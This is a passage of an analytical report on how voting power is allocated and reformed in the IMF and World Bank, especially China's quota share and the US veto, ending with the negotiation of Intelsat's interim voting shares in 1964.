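After the governors approve new quotas with 85 percent of the votes, each member must still consent to its own quota change, which in some countries requires an act of the legislature. The governors can decide that no increase takes effect until enough members have consented, or until the members have accepted an amendment to the Articles. A government can therefore vote for a reform and still delay it for years.

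| Reform | Governors' decision | Took effect | China's quota share afterwards | Whose consent was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc increases | September 2006 | Soon afterwards | 3.7 percent | Nobody's |
| Quota and voice reform | April 2008 | March 2011 | 4.0 percent | Many members' acceptance of an amendment |
| Fourteenth Review | December 2010 | January 26, 2016 | 6.4 percent | The US Congress's |
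| Fifteenth Review | February 2020 | No increase | 6.4 percent | The US administration's |
| Sixteenth Review | December 2023 | Not by October 2026 | 6.4 percent, if it takes effect | The US Congress's |

The 2006 reform was quick because it required almost nothing of most members. Only China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey received larger quotas, and total quotas grew by just 1.8 percent. Every other member's share fell by less than 2 percent of its previous size. After the governors voted, only those four countries had to act, and it was in their interest to do so.

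In 2008 the governors adopted the new formula, approved quota increases for 54 members and voted to triple basic votes. The United States and several other rich countries gave up part of the increase that the formula would have allowed them. Tripling basic votes required an amendment, and the quota increases could not take effect until it did. Nearly three years passed before enough members had completed their domestic procedures. Congress approved the American part in 2009, and the delay after that came from other governments that were slow to act on a matter little known to their voters.

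The 2010 package was much larger. It doubled total quotas, moved more than six percentage points of quota share to fast-growing economies, and made China the third-largest member. It also included an amendment requiring members to elect all the Executive Directors, whereas the five largest members had previously appointed their own. The quota increases could take effect only once members with at least 70 percent of quotas had consented to them and the amendment was in force.

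The link to the amendment let Congress block the whole package. The other members could have reached 70 percent of quotas without the United States, but not the 85 percent of votes that an amendment requires. The link also protected the US share, which would have fallen below 10 percent if the other members had doubled their quotas while the American quota stayed the same.

The American government had helped negotiate the package and wanted Congress to approve it. The cost was hard to object to, since the larger American quota would replace an equal amount that the United States had already promised to lend the Fund. In March 2014, Senate leaders removed the approval from a bill to help Ukraine because it was endangering the rest of the bill. Congress never voted the reform down, but it didn't approve it until December 2015, as part of a large spending law. According to the IMF, the amendment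 took effect on January 26, 2016, after which members could pay for their new quotas.

China's economy kept growing during those five years, but the reform gave it a share that members had negotiated in 2010 from figures that were already a little old. *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, another Boston University publication, identifies the 2010 package as the last realignment of quota shares, so by 2026 the distribution of votes was sixteen years old.

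### Borrowing without moving votes

The Fund could wait because it had other sources of money. Under the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a group of members and central banks promise to lend it up to agreed amounts if its quota resources run short. It can also sign temporary loan agreements with individual countries. Lenders are repaid with interest but get no votes for their loans, whereas a member that pays for a larger quota gains votes for as long as it keeps that quota.

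After the financial crisis of 2008, members expanded the NAB about tenfold. For most of the time that the 2010 reform was stuck in Congress, the Fund could borrow more through the NAB than the total of all members' quotas. It could lend much more than before, and the United States, Europe and Japan had given up very little voting power.

This weakened the bargaining position of countries such as China. The Congressional Research Service points out that voting reform usually takes place when members decide to increase an institution's resources. A rising member can then offer money that the others need and ask for votes in return. If that member will lend the money without getting votes, or others will lend it, the Fund no longer needs to make that exchange. China has been willing to contribute more to the parts of the IMF and the World Bank where contributions have little or no effect on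 votes. This may have earned it goodwill, but it also removed some of the pressure for reform.

The Fifteenth Review shows that borrowing could completely replace a quota increase. IMF staff simulated quota increases of 50, 75 or 100 percent and argued that the Fund should continue to rely mainly on permanent quotas, with borrowing as a supplement. In a further paper, they considered linking part of the increase to GDP and limiting how far any member's share could be diluted, to make a realignment easier to accept for members that would lose share.

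The Trump administration opposed any quota increase, saying that the Fund already had enough money, and the governors could not approve one without American votes. They closed the review in February 2020 with quotas unchanged, and members agreed to double the NAB instead. Congress had taken five years to approve the 2010 quota changes, but it took about two months to approve the American share of this loan commitment, which it included in its first large pandemic relief law in March 2020. The pandemic surely helped. The loan also gave nobody a reason to argue about voting shares, because it brought China no new votes, but two cases can't show how much that contributed.

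Borrowing has disadvantages for the Fund because loans expire, and lenders can refuse to renew them or ask for something in exchange. Jay Shambaugh, then the senior US Treasury official for international affairs, argued for larger quotas on these grounds. TRENDS MENA's *US Treasury pushing to increase IMF funding by raising quota obligations* quotes him saying larger quotas would give the Fund "a more consistent and predictable level of resources". His proposal became the basis of the next review.

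### The Sixteenth Review and the wait for American consent

In December 2023 the governors approved a 50 percent quota increase for every member, which would bring total quotas to 715.7 billion SDRs, or about 960 billion dollars. Because the percentage is the same for every member, no one's share would change. Colodenco and colleagues call an increase without any redistribution unprecedented in the Fund's recent history.

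The plan mainly replaces the IMF's borrowing from members with quota money. As quotas rise, members would scale back the NAB and let the temporary loans lapse. The Bretton Woods Committee is an American group that supports the Fund and the World Bank. Its guide, *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, presents the unchanged shares as an advantage for the United States, which would keep its veto while no other country gained power relative to the rest.

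This time the governors required consent from members with 85 percent of quotas before any increase could take effect. The United States has over 17 percent, so no increase can happen without its consent, even though the plan contains no amendment for Congress to hold up. The Articles did not require a threshold that high, and in 2010 the governors had set it at 70 percent. But the governors needed American votes to approve the plan, and a lower threshold would have let the other members go ahead alone and dilute the United States below the share it needs for a veto.

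Members originally had until November 2024 to consent. The Executive Board has repeatedly extended the deadline, as it did after 2010 while waiting for Congress. Each extension keeps the agreement from lapsing, but members face no penalty for consenting late and gain nothing from consenting promptly.

The Biden administration negotiated the increase, and the second Trump administration has also supported it. The White House asked Congress to approve it in its budget requests for 2026 and 2027, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *The President's FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions*. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent repeated the commitment to secure approval, as the journalist David Lawder reported. But congressional appropriators, who draft the spending bills, left out the language the administration had requested. The Center for Global Development,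 a research group that follows aid policy, notes that the increase can't go ahead without Congress's approval.

The sums may be part of the difficulty. A 50 percent increase would add about 41.5 billion SDRs to the American quota. An amendment to the annual defence bill, proposed in the US House of Representatives (2026) in June 2026, tied the new quota to cancelling authority for about 9.2 billion SDRs of American lending under the NAB. The total US commitment would therefore have risen by some 32 billion SDRs. In 2010 the quota increase and the cut in NAB lending had been equal. The Treasury holds that the exchange has no budget cost, because the United States receives a claim on the Fund in return, but a sceptical legislator can still fairly describe it as a larger commitment.

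The increase had still not taken effect in October 2026, almost three years after the governors voted for it. During the delay after 2010, legislators could object that China was getting a larger share. The Sixteenth Review does not raise China's share relative to that of the United States, it preserves the US veto, and administrations from both parties have supported it. If Congress can delay even this increase, its delays must owe a good deal to the IMF's low priority in American politics and less to any plan to hold China back, though the effect on members waiting for the increase is much the same.

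### What the members want

China wants IMF quotas realigned soon. According to Caixin Global's *China renews calls for IMF quota reform* (2025), China renewed its call in April 2025, arguing that emerging and developing countries produce about 60 percent of world output but have 40 percent of the votes. The output share is measured at purchasing power parity. The Group of 24, a coalition of emerging and developing countries, has said that underrepresenting its members harms the Fund's legitimacy.

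The countries that consider the present shares unfair have not agreed on better ones. China would benefit from the existing formula, and would benefit more from one that relied more on GDP. Many poorer countries would want more weight on PPP, or more basic votes, which help the smallest members most. But raising basic votes alone would reduce China's voting share, because its quota is large. The coalition's members therefore share a clear demand only while they leave the new shares unspecified.

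Colodenco and colleagues looked for a quota formula that members could approve. They required that the United States keep its ability to block decisions, that the euro area and Britain together keep theirs, that China not gain a veto, and that emerging and developing countries gain as a group. One of their proposals raises the weight of GDP to 85 percent, leaves variability at 15 percent, and drops openness and reserves. It also lowers the compression factor to 0.903, which reduces large members' shares more than before. Because they doubt that members would agree to drop openness, they offer a second version that keeps it at 15 percent and drops variability instead. If some of the poorest countries still lost share, they would compensate them in other ways, such as with more seats on the Executive Board.

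Their conditions take the existing vetoes as given, and they quote the economist Paulo Nogueira Batista's observation that "veto power is used to protect veto power." This is realistic for a proposal covering the next few years. It also means any formula they recommend has been fitted to a political result, much as the first one was in 1944.

Successive American administrations have supported a larger, quota-based Fund but have been wary of giving China more votes. The Congressional Research Service has given Congress arguments on both sides. A larger Chinese share could make developing countries more willing to accept the Fund's advice, and would bring in more Chinese money. Against this, the Service cites Chinese conduct that it considers contrary to American interests or the institutions' impartiality. Chinese officials have reportedly pressed World Bank staff to improve China's rating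 in a prominent publication, and Chinese lenders have obstructed efforts to reduce poor countries' debts.

Some of these complaints concern the World Bank or China's own lending, and do not directly affect how a quota formula measures its economy. They matter if votes are also a reward for good behaviour. A bill in Congress would make that idea American law. Under the version introduced in April 2026, as summarised in congress.wiki's *Exchange Rate Accountability Act of 2026* (2026), the Treasury would have to check whether any of the ten largest members seeking a larger quota had been open about its exchange-rate policy and met its reporting duties over the previous year. If not, the United States would have to oppose the increase, unless the president granted a waiver. A committee of the US House of Representatives (2026) sent an amended version to the full House in June. China is the obvious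 target, but the test would also apply to American allies.

The United States also has a grievance, because the formula gives it a smaller share of quotas than its share of the world economy. Like China, and unlike Europe, it would gain from a formula based mostly on GDP. The European Union has about 25.3 percent of quotas, and the Atlantic Council calculates that the present formula would cut this to 23.4 percent. A formula based on GDP alone would cut it much further, because the EU's share of GDP, on the formula's blended measure, is only 17.29 percent.

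European governments therefore have good reason to defend openness as a variable, even though the present formula would already reduce their share. France would lose 1.30 percentage points of quota share under the formula, but Ireland and Luxembourg would gain. Japan, which would lose a third of its share under the formula, is a natural partner for the large European countries if they want to block a change.

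In 2023 the members agreed to raise every quota by the same percentage, probably because only an equal increase avoided all these disputes. It gave the Fund permanent money and let each government tell its public that the country had lost nothing. The members left the gap between China's share of the votes and its share of the world economy for the next review.

Members have offered China some recognition in other forms. The Fund created a new post of Deputy Managing Director in 2011, and a Chinese citizen has held it since. Such posts bring access and some influence over the staff, and the United States and Europe lose no votes by agreeing to them. They are also much easier to withdraw than a quota, because they rest on custom rather than on the Articles.

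### The Diriyah principles

When the members approved the Sixteenth Review, they also promised to work on realigning quotas. They asked the Executive Board to develop possible approaches by June 2025, including a new quota formula, for use in the Seventeenth Review, which is due to end in 2028.

By April 2025, IMF members had adopted a more modest goal. The Diriyah Declaration, named after a town in Saudi Arabia, called for members to agree first on general principles and turn to quota formulas and shares only later. The Saudi finance minister chairs the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), the committee of ministers that advises the Fund, and he referred to the declaration in his 2025 statements.

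The Executive Board considered the resulting *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* in April 2026. Under the eight principles (IMF, 2026), quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, while the shares of the poorest members should be protected. A formula remains a guide, alongside other considerations that members find relevant. According to the preamble, members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets its own standards, and have agreed to work on a new one.

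Under the fifth principle, no single review should bring "excessive change" to a member's share, up or down, but the principle sets no numerical limit. Japan and the European countries can cite it against a large loss, and the United States can cite it against a large gain for China. China's gap is so wide that almost any serious attempt to close it in one review would look excessive to someone. The principle also calls for regular and timely adjustments, so China could still gain through a series of small steps. That would require the steps to follow one another, which they have not done since 2010.

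According to the second principle, "Voice and representation at the IMF entail both rights and responsibilities", including effective support for the Fund and its purposes. The United States can read this as a reason to make China's votes depend on its exchange-rate policy. China can answer that supporting the Fund includes paying for an agreed quota increase, which the United States has not yet done. The eighth principle strengthens that answer because it calls for all members to implement completed reviews in good time. However, the principles give members no way to force another member to do so.

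The IMFC chair's statement of April 17, 2026, endorsed the principles and asked members to complete their approvals of the Sixteenth Review "with no further delay" (IMF 2026). At the same meeting, the ministers failed for the eighth time to agree on a joint statement. China criticised the lack of progress on governance reform in its own statement, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026). Agreement on such general principles is therefore weak evidence that members are closer to agreeing on quota shares.

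By the annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, the United States was focused on what the Fund should do about China's economic policies. IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026) reports that Bessent urged the Fund to scrutinise "non-market policies and practices and exchange rates". He warned that it would otherwise risk being sidelined. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that he also restated American support for a strong, quota-based Fund, but said that it had sufficient resources. The first Trump administration gave the same reason for refusing any increase in the Fifteenth Review. If the United States holds to this position in the Seventeenth, China will have little to offer in exchange for votes, because the Fund's largest member will see no need for the money.

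## Voting shares at the World Bank

World Bank members can issue new shares, and so change one another's votes, with a 75 percent majority, whereas changing quotas at the IMF takes 85 percent. The United States therefore can't block a change in the Bank's voting shares on its own. Reforms agreed since 2008 have raised China's share of the votes in the IBRD, the Bank's main lending arm, from 2.78 to 5.71 percent. China still has fewer votes than Japan, and the last two shareholding reviews, in 2020 and 2025, reallocated no votes.

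### Shares, basic votes and majorities

An IBRD member has one vote for each share it holds, plus its basic votes. The Bank allots shares to members roughly by the size of their economies, and each member decides whether to buy them. The *Articles of Agreement of the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development* allow the Bank to use only a fifth of a member's subscription for its operations. The rest guarantees the Bank's borrowing.

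*How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) reports that basic votes fell from more than 10 percent of the total at the start to 2.8 percent as the number of shares grew. An amendment has since fixed them at 5.55 percent, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025).

The table below combines the rules in the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* with the majorities given in the Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) and by the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Development Committee is a group of ministers that advises the Bank.

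| Majority | Decisions | Needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Every member | Changing the right to withdraw, the limit on members' liability, or members' right to a proportionate part of new shares | Any one member |
| 85 percent of all votes and three-fifths of members | Other amendments to the Articles, including any change in basic votes | More than 15 percent of votes, or more than two-fifths of members |
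| 75 percent of all votes | Issuing new shares | More than 25 percent of votes |
| 50 percent of votes | Approving projects | Half the votes |

The Congressional Research Service gave the American share as 15.84 percent in one version of its 2025 briefing and 16.07 percent in another. Either share is enough to block an amendment, but the United States needs allies to block new shares. Under the shares agreed in 2018, the United States and Japan would together have 22.70 percent of the votes. Any other member with at least 2.31 percent, such as Italy, could bring the total above 25 percent, which is enough to block new shares.

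The Articles also protect members' shares without relying on voting majorities. When the Bank increases its authorised capital, each member has a pre-emptive right to buy the same proportion of the new shares as it holds of the old ones. A member with 10 percent of the capital can buy 10 percent of the increase and keep its 10 percent share, even if it voted against the increase. Voting shares can change only if some members choose not to use this right in full.

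Vestergaard and Wade regard the right as a veto that every member holds over its own dilution, and they want to remove it from the Articles, which all 189 members would have to accept. In practice the right has been weaker than a veto. A member has to pay for the extra shares, and the United States has to ask Congress for the money. Many governments have also let their voting shares shrink slightly to reach an agreement. Still, the right lets the United States avoid dilution without blocking anything.

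### Japan's rise and the 1989 amendment

An undated voting table in the World Bank's archives, apparently from the 1970s, lists Japan fifth with 3.6 percent of the votes, behind the United States (22.4 percent), Britain, Germany and France. Shareholdings at the Bank normally followed IMF quotas, so a fast-growing country had to wait for the IMF to raise its quota before it could gain a larger share of the Bank's votes.

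In February 1979 the Bank authorised a special share increase for Japan without waiting. According to a paper in the World Bank's archives, a country willing to take on the responsibilities of a larger economy quickly could reasonably expect its shares to catch up quickly too, so the increase was not a "reward" for services to the Bank. The distinction is small, since in either case Japan got votes sooner because it was helping.

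Japan's greatest leverage came from the IDA, the Bank's arm for the poorest countries. Donors have to refill the IDA every few years, so a rising donor can regularly ask for something in return. By August 1986 Japan was paying almost 19 percent of the IDA's funding, second only to the United States, and was demanding a larger voice in the Bank. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Cheapskates* reported that this demand had further complicated efforts to raise $12 billion for the IDA's next three years. The Reagan administration had offered $2.8 billion, and the other donors still had to find the rest.

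*Buying Influence* (Xu 2015), a thesis based on interviews and the Bank's archives, describes two deals in 1986 and 1987 that linked contributions to the IDA with votes in the IBRD. Japan made one with Britain and another, which Xu calls "hidden", with the United States. Since the 1960s, rising countries had resisted paying more without gaining more influence, and Japan was now rich enough to insist on more influence in return.

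More votes for Japan meant a smaller share for others, and the American share was falling toward 20 percent. Under the Articles of 1944, an amendment needed four-fifths of the votes, so a member with 20 percent or less could not block one. In 1989 the members raised the requirement to 85 percent, which lowered the blocking line to 15 percent. The United States could now let its share fall and keep its veto, as it had at the IMF in the 1970s. By the eve of the 2008 reforms, Japan had 7.84 percent of the votes and the United States had 16.34 percent, enough to block an amendment under the new rule but not under the old one.

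The United States could obtain this protection, even though it could not have blocked Japan's new shares alone, because it could have bought its own proportionate part of any capital increase and stayed above 20 percent. It could therefore ask for something in return for accepting a smaller share. The other members lost nothing immediately from the lower blocking line, but they gave up the chance to amend the Articles without American consent in later years.

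The United States sought even more at the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the arm of the Bank that invests in private companies. 22 U.S.C. § 282n authorises the American governor to accept the same increase in the majority required for amendments, from four-fifths to 85 percent. It also authorises an increase from three-quarters to four-fifths in the majority required for capital increases. This would lower the voting power needed to block new IFC shares from 25 to 20 percent, whereas the IBRD's threshold stayed at 25 percent.

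### The 2010 voice reform

By 2008 Japan was among the members that stood to lose voting share. In October 2008 and April 2010, the Bank's members agreed on the two steps of a "voice" reform to give more influence to what they called developing and transition countries. The first step raised basic votes, and the second issued new shares to selected members. Officially, the group's share of the vote rose from 42.60 percent to 44.06 percent and then to 47.19 percent. Its members also had to pay for their new shares. Common Dreams (2010) reported that they would supply $1.6 billion of the $5.1 billion in new paid-in capital.

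The table below lists six large shareholders and France, from the largest gain to the largest loss. The shares come from Vestergaard and Wade, and the last column and last row are calculated from them.

| Percent of votes | Before 2008 | After the 2010 reform | After the 2018 reform | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.78 | 4.45 | 5.71 | +2.93 |
| India | 2.78 | 2.93 | 2.93 | +0.15 |
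| Germany | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.07 | −0.41 |
| United States | 16.34 | 15.98 | 15.87 | −0.47 |
| United Kingdom and France, each | 4.29 | 3.75 | 3.73 | −0.56 |
| Japan | 7.84 | 6.89 | 6.83 | −1.01 |
| Developing and transition countries | 42.60 | 47.19 | 47.40 | +4.80 |
| The same without China | 39.82 | 42.74 | 41.69 | +1.87 |

The United States gave up only 0.36 percentage points of voting share by 2010, while Japan gave up 0.95 and Britain and France 0.54 each. China gained 1.67 points and overtook all the European members.

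Vestergaard and Wade think the official gain of 4.59 points overstates the reform's effect. The list of developing and transition countries includes South Korea, Singapore, Poland and Hungary, and nobody has revised it since 2008. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank shareholding review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025) sorts countries by income instead and puts the high-income countries' share above 60 percent, leaving less than 40 percent for the rest. Some of the difference arises because countries on the official list have since grown rich, not because the original count was flawed.

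Developing countries also didn't get all the votes they were promised. Several did not buy the shares allotted to them, often because their parliaments did not approve the money. Before the 2018 reform, the group's share had slipped to 46.9 percent, a real gain of about 4.3 points. Vestergaard and Wade call the shortfall largely self-inflicted, but they also see why a poor country might not buy the shares. Unlike a bigger quota at the IMF, a bigger shareholding at the Bank doesn't entitle a country to borrow more.

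The reform was supposed to help low-income countries, which gained votes in the first step and lost some of them in the second. Participants told Vestergaard and Wade that the new shares reflected "backroom deals" more than any consistent rule. The members agreed not to reuse the method and promised a review every five years, guided by a new formula.

### The 2018 capital increase

The members agreed on that formula in 2016. It has far fewer ingredients than the IMF's. Leaving aside a compression factor like the IMF's, a country's calculated share is

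0.8 × its share of GDP + 0.2 × its share of contributions to the IDA.

The formula uses the same blend of GDP measures as the IMF's. Four-fifths of the weight on contributions goes to the last three IDA fundraising rounds, and the rest goes to earlier ones. A donor can therefore raise its calculated share within a few years by giving more, so the formula builds in the kind of exchange Japan negotiated in the 1980s. Developing countries proposed that the interest they had paid on Bank loans also count as a contribution, but most shareholders refused.

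The formula, like the IMF's, is not binding. It took another 18 months of negotiation to agree on a capital increase, and the United States turned down the Bank's request for one in October 2017. American opposition was enough to delay the plan even though the United States had well under 25 percent of the votes. The Bank wanted American money, and many other rich members were unlikely to outvote their ally.

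In April 2018 the members agreed to add 13 billion dollars in paid-in capital, of which 7.5 billion was for the IBRD. China was to receive 60,265 of roughly half a million new IBRD shares. Its share of the votes would rise from 4.45 to 5.71 percent, while no other member's would rise by more than 0.04 percentage points. Press reports and the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank general capital increase to be formalised in October* (2018) gave China's new share as 6.01 percent, which is its share of the capital. Its share of the votes is lower because of basic votes.

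In return, China accepted worse borrowing terms. *World Bank shareholders approve $13 bln capital increase* (AFP, carried by Space War, 2018) describes higher interest rates for richer borrowers and a gradual fall in lending to China. Devex's *What a $13B capital increase means for World Bank lending* adds that the IBRD was to direct 70 percent of its resources to lower-income countries, except in a crisis. Steven Mnuchin, then US Treasury secretary, called the agreement "a package transaction". China's vice finance minister, Zhu Guangyao, supported the extra capital but objected to the new loan prices and the rules for ending countries' eligibility to borrow.

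It is doubtful that China got a good deal. It stayed in third place, 1.12 percentage points behind Japan, and the executive director for Brazil's group of countries expected little change in how the board voted. A Congressional Research Service briefing put China's share of the world economy at 18.7 percent at purchasing power parity, more than three times its new share of the votes. However, the loan terms applied to all richer borrowers, so China did not accept them only in exchange for votes, and it would probably have faced American pressure to borrow less anyway.

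Most of the votes China gained came from other developing and transition countries. Between the 2010 and 2018 agreements, China's share rose by 1.26 points, but the share of the whole group, including China, rose by only 0.21, so the other countries in the group lost 1.05. Part of that loss came from stock they had failed to buy after 2010. Saudi Arabia lost the most, 0.139 points, followed by the United States with 0.109. No member could lose more than 5 percent of its previous share, and 68 members, mostly small and poor, lost nothing. The losses were small enough that 92 governments accepted them.

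### The 2025 review

The next review, in 2020, ended without a realignment. Members with more than half the votes supported closing the review, while members with about a fifth wanted to keep looking for options. Many members thought it was too soon to start again because the shares agreed in 2018 were still on offer.

The 2025 review ran from January 2025 to the spring of 2026. It found that 45 of the 189 members were under-represented according to the formula. Staff simulated 17 changes, from a few thousand shares for selected countries to a general issue of 250,000, and most of these would have protected the smallest poor members from losing votes. According to the Development Committee's report, support fell short of the 75 percent needed to issue new shares and the 85 percent needed to raise basic votes.

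The report doesn't say which members refused. Since new shares failed at a threshold of 75 percent, members with more than a quarter of the votes must have withheld their support, so the United States can't have been the only one. It could have blocked the increase in basic votes by itself, although the increase didn't threaten its veto. The simulation raised basic votes from 5.55 to 8 percent of the total. If the United States began with 15.84 percent of the votes, it would have ended with about 15.4 percent, and basic votes would have had to approach 11 percent before it lost the veto. China would also have lost a little voting share, as it would from higher basic votes at the IMF.

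Vestergaard and Wade, who interviewed more than a dozen directors, staff members and observers, attribute a motive to each of the large shareholders. The United States is determined to keep China's gains marginal. Japan, which had pressed for faster adjustment in the 1980s, refuses to fall behind China, and one person told them Japan "would rather sink to the bottom of the sea". The Europeans want to protect their guaranteed seats. The Articles let the five largest shareholders each appoint a director, and France and Britain both kept that right after 2010 only because they tied for fifth place and the board made a temporary exception. If shares followed the size of economies, India would enter the top five and Germany would be the only European country with a guaranteed seat.

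These interviews are anonymous and mostly record what people say about other governments, but they fit the voting shares well. The 2018 agreement moved China closer to Japan but left it in third place, and members have not agreed on a realignment since. China might still gain about a percentage point before members had to decide whether it should outrank Japan.

The review gave poorer countries a package of "voice" measures instead of more votes. The Bank will train directors and their staff, bring five more officials from borrowing countries to Washington on secondment, and set up a board working group on low-income countries, which together have 2 percent of the votes. None of these measures required an amendment or new money. Proposals that did require an amendment failed, including a rule that a new president must have the support of a majority of members as well as a majority of votes.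 The outcome closely matches the worst of the three that Vestergaard and Wade had sketched in their 2025 paper.

### American influence over loans

Projects need only half the votes, so the American veto does not cover them. Researchers have still found that the Bank's lending follows American interests, as they have at the IMF. *In the Shadow of Intervention* (Carnegie and Clark, 2020) surveys this work. Studies by Andersen, Hansen and Markussen and by Fleck and Kilby found that American allies receive more aid from the Bank, and Kersting and Kilby found that they also receive it faster. Clark and Dolan report that countries that vote with the United States in the UN General Assembly tend to have fewer policy conditions on one type of loan.

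Kaja and Werker found that countries with a director on the Bank's own board also receive more projects, which may be one reason governments care so much about keeping their seats.

Carnegie and Clark collected the Bank's policy reforms from 1944 to 2018 and examined who gained from them. American allies benefited more often than other countries. Other countries tended to benefit when the Bank's projects there were doing badly, which is when they have most reason to stop cooperating or look elsewhere. Carnegie and Clark think staff favour the leading members without being told to, because they expect those members to intervene if they don't. This is plausible, but hard to distinguish in the data from unrecorded requests.

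*The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) reports that around 70 percent of World Bank and IMF funds go to countries aligned with the G7, the group of large rich democracies. Those countries may also be larger or better able to repay, so the figure alone is not evidence of favouritism.

### The end of lending to China

The Bank plans to phase out its lending to China by 2031 (BNN Bloomberg, *World Bank to phase out lending to China by 2031*, 2026). Ma (2026), in *China’s World Bank journey hits lending limit*, attributes the decision to China's greater wealth and to American pressure, and notes that China is now the world's largest government lender to other countries. In October 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the step "long overdue" (IANS).

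China will keep its shares and votes once it stops borrowing, because neither depends on borrowing. It will no longer have a reason to resist higher interest rates for richer borrowers, as it did in 2018, and like other lenders it will want the Bank's loans repaid. Chinese companies will still compete for contracts on projects in other countries. According to Vestergaard and Wade, American officials already complain that Chinese companies win too many of these contracts.

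The change also weakens an argument against giving China more votes. A director from a rich country asked Vestergaard and Wade, "Since when do the customers control a bank?" China will soon stop borrowing from the Bank, and it is becoming a larger donor. *China in the Multilateral Development System* (Mitchell 2026) finds that China's contributions to development organisations have grown more than tenfold since 2010, to over 3 billion dollars in 2024, with much of the recent growth going to the IDA. These contributions raise China's calculated share under the Bank's formula, but China gains no votes until members holding 75 percent of the votes agree to issue the shares.

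Once China stops borrowing, the United States can't offer it easier loans, and China can't accept more expensive ones in exchange for votes, as it did in 2018. The Bank may also lose dependable interest income. Eco-Business' *World Bank’s China exit could lead to ‘shrinking balance sheet’* cites the green finance specialist Christoph Nedopil Wang, who warns that the Bank's balance sheet could shrink without such a large borrower. China's main remaining offer is its donations. Vestergaard and Wade suggest a bargain in which China would pay much more into the IDA and receive more votes, while the United States would keep its veto and pay less.

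China may also soon count as a high-income country. If the Bank keeps its 2008 list, China's votes will still count towards the developing countries' official share of 47.4 percent. Without them, the share would be 41.7 percent. At the Development Committee's October 2026 meeting in Bangkok, China's finance minister, Lan Fo'an, asked the Bank to correct the severe under-representation of some members, according to Yicai's *蓝佛安：中国愿与世行持续深化互利共赢合作* (2026). The next scheduled review is in 2030, a year before the lending is due to end.

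## Intelsat's interim votes of 1964

Intelsat's founding agreement of August 1964 gave the United States 61 percent of the votes, nearly twice the share that the 1943 plans for the IMF would have given it. The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone and block any decision. The other members accepted this partly because the terms were interim, and the agreement required a conference on permanent terms by the spring of 1969. Fourteen kinds of decision also needed some of the other members' votes.

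### Why the United States wanted partners

In early 1964 the United States was the only country that had developed and launched communications satellites. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for talks in Rome, estimated that European countries would need at least several years to launch their own communications satellites and many more to compete with an American system. William Gilbert Carter, a former State Department official, recalls in Seavey's *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (1985) that some people in Washington thought the United States should simply build the system and let others use it.

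The main argument for sharing was political. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first man into space, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. In April 1961 Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote that such satellites offered the "greatest promise in capturing the initiative in space from the USSR", according to Edward Welsh of the White House's Space Council in an interview with the COMSAT History Project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which recommends Intelsat as one model for an AI project, adds that American officials hoped to win influence in developing countries. Imposing a system on other countries would have won the United States less goodwill.

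Sharing also made commercial sense, because an international call needs equipment at both ends. Foreign governments, which ran the telephone service in most countries, had to build ground stations or let American companies build them. The United States also needed their votes to reserve radio frequencies for satellites, because governments agreed on frequencies in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in which each country had one vote.

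The choice of satellite affected how many countries could take part. The telephone company AT&T wanted a fleet of satellites at medium altitude. Each ground station would have needed two or three large antennas to follow the satellites across the sky, an expense that only busy routes could justify. A synchronous satellite stays above the same point on the equator, so a cheaper fixed antenna is enough. Carter believed that some European telephone administrations favoured AT&T's design because it would keep calls between north and south passing through London and Paris.

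AT&T argued that the delay on a synchronous satellite would spoil conversation. During an ITU conference in 1963, American officials let delegates in Geneva telephone their UN ambassadors in New York through an experimental one. Carter thought the calls settled the argument. They probably changed minds, but the State Department's paper of February 1964 still treated the choice as open until September 1965. A country that joined early could therefore hope to influence a decision that mattered a great deal to it.

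Some State Department officials had wanted to create the organisation in a forum like the UN, with one vote for each country. Carter and others expected years of debate and no agreement. They preferred to begin with the countries whose traffic would make the system pay, first Western Europe and Canada, then Australia and Japan. Weighted votes suited Western Europe too, since it had more traffic than most of the world. Slotten (2015), in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*, cites British cabinet committee minutes from November 1963 as evidence that Britain looked to the IMF as a model.

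### Europe negotiates as a bloc

Britain and Canada asked for talks in September 1962, within weeks of the American law that started the project. Carter worried that the other Europeans would suspect a special deal between Washington and London, so he toured Western Europe in November to brief their governments too. He told Seavey that his visits led the Europeans to conclude that the United States could pick them off if they bargained separately. By February 1964, 22 governments had formed a European Conference on Satellite Communications, and an Italian diplomat, Ambassador Ortona, spoke for all of them.

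Comsat, the company that would represent the United States in the system, would have preferred to negotiate with each country separately, as telephone companies had always done. In March 1964, Chayes reported in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that the State Department had proposed informal bilateral sessions on Comsat's behalf, and Ortona had replied that the Europeans were "determined to negotiate in common". A British official told the Americans that the British and French governments considered the political stake "enormous", because they agreed on every point and were leading the rest of Europe together.

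The Europeans had few threats to make. According to Forethought, they considered threatening to build a rival system but realised their technology was not good enough. They could still refuse to invest or to connect their telephone networks, and they had some influence over a plan for the Pentagon to share the commercial satellites. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join a system with half its capacity reserved for the American military. Chayes thought the plan's success might depend on not irritating the Europeans unnecessarily.

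The bloc also helped the United States, since one negotiation was faster than a dozen. To balance the bloc, the Americans insisted on bringing Canada, Japan and Australia into the talks. They were more cautious about the Soviet Union, which agreed in February 1964 to discuss a global system. According to a note in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, Chayes advised waiting until June, when the European negotiations would be far enough along to minimize the risks of Soviet participation.

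### Comsat's two roles

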